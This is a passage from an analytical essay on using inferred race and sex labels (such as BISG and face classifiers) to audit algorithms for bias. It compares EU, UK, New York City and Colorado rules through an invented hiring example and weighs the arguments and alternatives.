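Sex and gender are not on the list, so the act doesn't ban software that labels faces male or female. However, it treats systems that infer protected traits from biometric data as high-risk, which brings additional duties. The ban also doesn't cover name-based methods like BISG, because a written name is not biometric data.

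The ban has an exception for labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission's guidelines accept labeling meant to ensure that a dataset represents different groups evenly, so a developer could probably use a race classifier to check the balance of its training photographs. It is less clear that an employer could treat its applicants' photographs as a dataset and run a classifier on them, since the purpose would be to record how the hiring tool treated each applicant.

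The AI Act also allows some use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. Article 10 originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the act in July 2026, extends the permission to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but Parliament and the member states insisted on "strictly necessary".

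The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work as well. It must protect the sensitive data, keep a record of why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must not give other parties access to the data, which could make it hard to hire an outside auditor of the kind New York City requires.

The permission doesn't distinguish between data people provide and data a company infers. An auditor could argue that it covers both, but the GDPR still requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to tell people how they use it. A company that never asked its applicants for the data would struggle to show that inferring it was strictly necessary. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk hiring tools until December 2027, so for now the AI Act permits such testing more clearly than it requires it.

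### One hiring audit under each set of rules

In this invented example, an employer uses a tool to choose which of 1,000 applicants to interview. Every applicant is either Black or white, and 400 of them decline to state their race.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported being white | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| Reported being Black | 150 | 66 | 44% |
| Did not answer | 400 | 160 | 40% |

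Of the people who did not answer, 250 are white and 150 are Black, but the employer does not know this. The tool selected 130 of these white applicants and 30 of these Black applicants. Among all 1,000 applicants, it selected 51% of white people and 32% of Black people, so the true impact ratio is 0.63.

**New York City.** The auditor uses only the 600 people who answered and reports an impact ratio of 0.88, with a note that race is unknown for 400 applicants. The audit complies with the law, and the tool appears to clear the 0.8 warning level easily. The auditor is not allowed to use names to check whether the missing applicants change the result.

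**Colorado.** SB21-169 covers only insurance, so this example applies the draft's method to a decision outside the law's scope. BIFSG labels all 1,000 applicants from their names and addresses. Suppose it correctly labels 200 of the 300 Black applicants and wrongly labels 70 of the 700 white applicants Black. If mislabeled applicants are selected at the same rate as others of their race, the measured selection rates are 48% for applicants labeled white and 37% for those labeled Black, an impact ratio of 0.77. The 11-point gap is well above the draft's threshold. The labels understate the disparity but still show it, because they include the people who did not answer.

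**The UK.** Under the ICO's approach, the employer may not fill in the missing answers from names. It could explain why it needs the information and ask again. If half of the 400 then answered, and they were typical of the rest, the impact ratio would fall to 0.71, which is closer to the truth than either American result. But if most of those who replied had been selected for interview, the second survey could make the tool look fairer than it is.

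**The EU.** The employer would be wise to start with the same survey. If too many people still did not answer, it could try to justify inferring their ethnicity from their names, and would have to record why nothing less intrusive would work. It would also need a method suited to local names, because BIFSG relies on American census tables. If the applicants had sent photographs, using software to label each applicant by race would probably violate the AI Act's ban. Using it to label them by sex would not violate the ban, but the GDPR would still apply.

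## Whether inference without asking is acceptable

Colorado, New York City, Britain and the EU have different rules partly because their lawmakers and regulators weigh the same few arguments differently. Supporters argue that inference can reveal discrimination that nobody would otherwise detect. Critics object that nobody asked the people being labeled, that race can't be determined from a name, and that labels made for an audit can be misused. Most of these objections are stronger against some uses of inference than others. The case for inference is strongest where the law forbids asking and nobody keeps the labels, and weakest where people have declined to answer or a leaked label could endanger them.

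### Discrimination that nobody can see

Bogen and colleagues make the basic case for having demographic labels by quoting a 2003 analysis of racial disparities in health care. The analysis accepted that having data on race doesn't ensure action to reduce those disparities, but argued that not having it "essentially guarantees that none of those actions will occur".

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it, mostly at tech companies. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data knew people's age and gender and often used them to look for bias. Few practitioners outside employment, health care and parts of finance had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. One product manager at a social media company was asked "Where's race?" after every assessment.

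In *Race Aware Algorithms*, a student report produced with the Greenlining Institute, a racial-equity group, Lee (2023) argues that leaving race out of a decision does not prevent bias. A loan officer who never asks about race still sees the applicant's name, schools and past addresses, and an algorithm trained on such details can repeat the same bias on a larger scale. Lee therefore wants companies to collect race data so they can test for discrimination.

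The best reply is that measuring a gap doesn't close it. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show data collection made outcomes fairer. Mortgage lending to minority communities rose after lenders had to report borrowers' race, but the rise may have already begun. Andrus and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some critics opposed collecting racial data without a firm commitment to reduce health inequalities. They feared that the figures would be used to blame disadvantaged communities for their poor health.

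This is a good reason to decide who will act on the result before an audit begins, but not to avoid measuring. In one health-care organization, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis, which they could fix. They had records of patients' languages, so they didn't need to infer them, but without any language data they would have missed the problem.

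### Averages and individuals

Defenders of inference also argue that an audit reporting only averages involves no decisions about individuals. Health care draws the distinction between groups and individuals most strictly. Experts there advise insurers to use estimated race only to compare groups and to keep it out of patients' medical records. At some banks, a compliance team runs BISG and sends back any model that fails, and the engineers who build the models never see the labels. This makes the test harder to game, but it can leave the engineers unsure why a model failed.

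The argument is convincing only if the labels stay out of other decisions. In the Ally case, the government first used race probabilities to estimate an average gap and later used them to choose who got checks. Airbnb cuts the link to a guest's account before it receives the label, which protects guests much better than a promise not to reuse the labels.

Some people may object to being sorted by race at all. One practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that their organization would not infer race or sexual orientation for any purpose without "fully informed user consent".

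### Consent and refusal

McCullough and Villeneuve (2025) make the fullest version of the consent argument in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. In their view, people have a right to choose whether, when, how and for what purpose they appear in a dataset. They think labeling someone without giving them a say violates that right, even if the label is accurate and causes no further harm. They want companies to ask people to opt in for a limited time and to let them change their minds.

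However, a strict consent rule can hide the discrimination that an audit is meant to find. In the invented hiring audit in the previous section, leaving out people who did not state their race raised the impact ratio from 0.63 to 0.88. In the guide for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen notes that some communities decline to answer or give inaccurate answers more often than others, probably because earlier data collection harmed them. Companies rarely let people opt out of inference-based audits, and unequal opt-out rates would skew the results. One person's refusal can therefore make it harder for others to show that they were treated unfairly.

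McCullough and Villeneuve accept part of this reply. They agree that inference can make an audit possible when too few people would answer a survey, and that it can sometimes pose fewer privacy risks. They write that companies using it should still follow the guidelines. But the guidelines include opt-in consent, and a company that could get consent from nearly everyone could usually ask for their race too. The advice is therefore least helpful where companies most want to use inference.

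Estimating someone's race after they refused to state it is also harder to justify than estimating it where the law forbids asking, because it overrides their choice. For example, if an employee of a large American company declines to state their race for the required government report, the employer may use its records or have someone judge by appearance.

Inferring race without asking can also be inaccurate. Bogen cites health-care research in which observers' labels disagreed with patients' own answers in up to 66% of cases, and some US agencies no longer accept race recorded by sight. Police stops are a reasonable exception, because a driver's own answer would not show what race the officer perceived. California requires officers to record the race they perceive.

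### Treating race as a fixed fact

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object to the idea that race is a fixed property of a person. They argue that governments and other institutions created racial groups by treating people differently, and that the categories still reflect that history. Until 1960, for example, American census takers recorded the race they thought a person was. The census then began asking people to identify their own race, which changed what it measured. A 1977 federal directive set out five racial and ethnic groups, and companies, schools and agencies across the country adopted them.

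Software that labels someone "82% Black" can make a historical classification look like a fact about the person. Self-reports, the usual benchmark for inferred labels, aren't fixed either. Studies have found that people's racial identification can change with their class position or after an arrest. If an arrest makes some people more likely to identify as Black, a comparison of arrest rates by self-identified race will partly reflect changes in identification that the arrests caused.

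But Hanna and colleagues don't want researchers to stop measuring race, which they accept helps to show whom an algorithm harms. They reject a proposal to replace racial categories with similar groups found by machine learning, because race affects people's lives even though society invented it. They want researchers to choose the aspect of race that fits the question, such as observed race for a study of discrimination and the race people select on a form for a study of disease rates.

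Surveys can ask people for their "reflected race", the race they believe others take them to be. This could ease the conflict between getting people's consent and measuring how others perceive them. A platform could use the question to study discrimination based on perceived race without guessing anyone's race. The answers would be imperfect, because people can misjudge how strangers see them, but they would come from the people concerned.

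### Who bears the errors

Gautam and colleagues argue that errors harm the groups that already have the most to lose. In their example, if most people in a dataset are men, labeling everyone with an unknown name male gives the highest overall accuracy, but the error rate is 0% for men and 100% for everyone else. They conclude that research can include everyone only if it stops using names to infer individuals' gender or race.

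Bogen answers that imperfect inference has still been "directionally informative", meaning it tends to show which group is doing worse. This is often true, but an auditor can't assume it. In Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's comparison of pandemic loans, BISG reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

Inference may give no useful estimate for some groups. BISG barely distinguished Native American and multiracial mortgage applicants from others, so a lender could pass a BISG audit while treating both groups badly. Self-reports would help, but small groups would still be hard to audit. A health-care practitioner interviewed by Andrus and colleagues worried that detailed categories could leave a patient as "an N of 1", with nobody to compare them with.

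### From auditing people to sorting them

A method that helps auditors check whether a bank rejects Black applicants can also be used to make a list of those applicants. Gautam and colleagues warn that labeling persecuted ethnic or religious groups by name can threaten their safety. ℓBISG predicted religious sect in Lebanon from surname lists written by a language model, which shows that an attacker might need few resources. An inaccurate method isn't necessarily safer, because a person wrongly labeled as a member of a persecuted group could also be attacked.

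Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* warns that audits could justify more surveillance of the groups that governments and companies already watch most closely. Institutions also repurpose existing tools. McCullough and Villeneuve cite a US government tool for assessing prisoners. The government built it to guide programs that reduce reoffending but later used it to decide on transfers, with racially unequal results.

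The availability of inference methods is only a partial defense of using them in audits, because an audit can also create new data about people. Defenders can argue that banning audits would not remove the methods. Anyone can download the census's name tables, and LinkedIn was already inferring its users' gender for advertising when it began using the labels to balance the candidates shown to recruiters. But a file listing the inferred race of every customer at a particular bank doesn't exist until someone creates it, and the bank can choose to delete it after an audit.

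The danger also depends on the trait. Bogen urges particular caution about traits that people can't observe, such as sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities. Inferring such a trait could reveal something a person keeps secret, or put them at risk in a country that punishes people for it. The long use of inferred race in American civil-rights enforcement is therefore not a precedent for inferring sexual orientation.

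### The objection to classifying by race at all

Opponents of race-conscious policy object to racial classification even when it is accurate and the data are well protected. In a 2003 dissent in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a case about law school admissions, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that when the government "places citizens on racial registers" and ties benefits or burdens to race, "it demeans us all". In 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, Justice Neil Gorsuch criticized the racial categories on application forms as the work of bureaucrats.

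Gorsuch criticized much the same federal scheme from the 1970s as Hanna and colleagues, partly for the same reason, that the categories are political inventions. But Gorsuch thinks institutions should stop treating people according to these categories, while Hanna and colleagues think ignoring race would leave existing inequalities in place.

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump applied the objection to disparate-impact law, which audits often support. He argued that liability for disparate impact "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race". The CFPB made a similar argument in its 2026 lending rule.

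But counting people by race is different from deciding by race. Justice Anthony Kennedy made this distinction in 2007, when he agreed that two school districts had gone too far in assigning pupils by race. He wrote that schools could continue "tracking enrollments, performance, and other statistics by race", because this did not treat any pupil differently. Thomas, too, objected to registers that affect what people receive. His objection applies more directly to Meta's steering of ads and the Ally payments than to an audit that reports an average and deletes its labels.

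Opponents of racial preferences also need racial data. The group that sued Harvard built much of its statistical case on the university's records of applicants' race. Without such records or a substitute, it is hard to show that an institution favors any group, including a minority.

California voters seem to have accepted the distinction. In 1996 they approved a ban on racial preferences in public employment, education and contracting. In 2003 Ward Connerly, who had led that campaign, backed Proposition 54, under which the state "shall not classify any individual by race, ethnicity, color or national origin". Nearly 64% voted against it. The measure had exceptions, and the campaign focused heavily on the possible loss of health data, so the vote doesn't show what Californians thought of inference. France, by contrast, rejects racial categories on principle, which makes it much harder to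 produce statistics on racial disparities there.

### What people say about being labeled

In the best available survey, researchers questioned 4,046 adults in Britain in December 2022 and January 2023. The survey was for the *Demographic Data Study* of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on the use of data and AI.

| To help test whether a service is fair, would you be comfortable with... | Comfortable | Neither | Uncomfortable |
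|---|---|---|---|
| giving your demographic details to a third-party organization? | 65% | 23% | 10% |
| an organization predicting your details from data it already holds? | 36% | 26% | 23% |

Survey respondents were clearly more comfortable with being asked than with prediction. The comparison is not exact, because the two questions also differed in who would hold the data. Still, fewer than a quarter objected to prediction, so the survey doesn't show that most people consider it unacceptable.

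The researchers also showed people pairs of randomly varied scenarios and asked which they preferred. People were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a scenario that used a full name than one that used a postcode. The drop was 18 points for social media activity and 26 points for a photograph of the person's face. People's discomfort therefore depends heavily on the source of the label, and BISG's inputs are among those they mind least.

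Keeping the prediction secret made a scenario 9 points less popular than telling people privately. People did not clearly prefer predictions about groups to predictions that could identify them, since the 3-point difference could be due to chance. Auditors see a large moral difference between the two, but these respondents apparently did not, or may have missed it in a complicated question. About a quarter of the answers were "don't know", and the researchers left them out.

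The prediction experiment showed no differences by respondents' own ethnicity, sex or disability, but a general survey of this size probably included too few people from each minority to detect modest differences. Studies of particular groups can show more. In one, Microsoft found that people with disabilities were willing to share data if it would help disabled people, and were most comfortable when disability organizations took part in collecting it.

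Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, consider giving communities a say in how organizations use such data. The British results suggest that the form of participation matters. People asked to share their details preferred scenarios in which they alone controlled the data. They liked control by a panel of ordinary citizens slightly less than control by the organization running the test.

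### Alternatives to guessing

Asking everyone is the simplest alternative, and experts generally prefer it. LinkedIn and YouTube have invited users to state their race and gender, but response rates to such requests tend to be low. When one social media company asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the users worried that the company would then decide what to hide from them. Leaked answers would also do more harm than leaked guesses.

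Asking only a random sample exposes fewer people, but the sample needs to be large. Suppose a lender approves 60% of its Black applicants, who make up a tenth of the total, and 70% of the rest. A survey with 1,000 replies would include about 100 Black applicants and estimate the 10-point gap with a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 11,000 replies. If 14% of people replied, as in Lockhart's survey of scholars, the lender would have to contact about 80,000 applicants. Even then, the result could be wrong if the people who replied differed from those who didn't.

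Official records can cover far more people. In 2007 the Federal Reserve combined race data from the Social Security Administration with a national sample of credit records, which let it study credit scores by race without inferring race from names. But it had a directive from Congress and considerable government resources, so a private lender can't simply repeat the study. The US government's race data are also often inconsistent or of poor quality, according to *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2024). Matching the files introduces further errors, which may be more common for people with hyphenated or very common surnames. Linking records also doesn't fully answer the consent objection, because people gave their race to an agency for a different purpose.

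Encrypted computation lets organizations calculate a total without showing each other the data behind it. In a simplified version with a bank and a civil-rights group, each applicant's phone records a 1 if the applicant is Black and a 0 if not. The phone splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, then sends one part to the bank and the other to the group.

| Approved applicant | Hidden answer | Part sent to the bank | Part sent to the group |
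|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 52 | −51 |
| B | 0 | 17 | −17 |
| C | 1 | 80 | −79 |
| **Total** | **2** | **149** | **−147** |

The bank and the group each add up their own column and share only the totals. Combining the totals shows that two of the approved applicants are Black, but neither the bank nor the group learns which two. Real systems choose the random numbers so that nobody can learn anything from one part alone. They also need extra protection for small groups, because a total for one person would reveal that person's answer.

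The method protects people's answers, but applicants must still be willing to respond, or an agency must supply its records. It also requires a partner that people trust. In the British survey, people much preferred sharing their data with a national statistics agency or a university to sharing it with a large tech company. But few organizations in Britain offered such a service in 2023, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023). Andrus and colleagues add that a third party would also have to make the difficult decisions about which groups to compare and what to do about a gap.

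| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | Good for those who answer, but refusals can skew the result | Low per person, but slow | The company may hold everyone's answers |
| Ask a sample | As above, with more random error for small groups | Moderate to high, especially if people are paid | Fewer people reveal their race |
| Link official records | Good coverage if the records and matches are good | High, and needs an agency's cooperation | The company need not see anyone's race, but people may not have agreed to this use |
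| Encrypted computation | Only as good as the answers or records used | High, and needs expertise and a trusted partner | Strong if the partners do not collude |
| Infer from names and addresses | Varies by group and can distort the gap | Low | No question to answer, and often no consent |

Combining methods can avoid some of these weaknesses. Meta paid a panel of users to report their race and used the answers to check BISG on its own platform. A lender could do the same with a few thousand customers, which would show how often its labels were wrong and whether the errors were related to loan decisions. The lender would still infer most customers' race without asking them, but it would no longer rely on error rates from voters in another state.

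Bogen reports that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought inference might be acceptable, given strong safeguards, in three situations: when it detects bias more accurately than people's actual characteristics would, when it produces only group-level results, or when no realistic alternative exists. Perceived race can meet the first condition. The second is not enough on its own, because a group-level result can still be badly wrong. The third is a useful test, though whether it is met can change. An American car lender generally may not ask applicants their race, so it has few realistic alternatives today, but an employer that has never tried a well-explained survey can't claim to lack alternatives.
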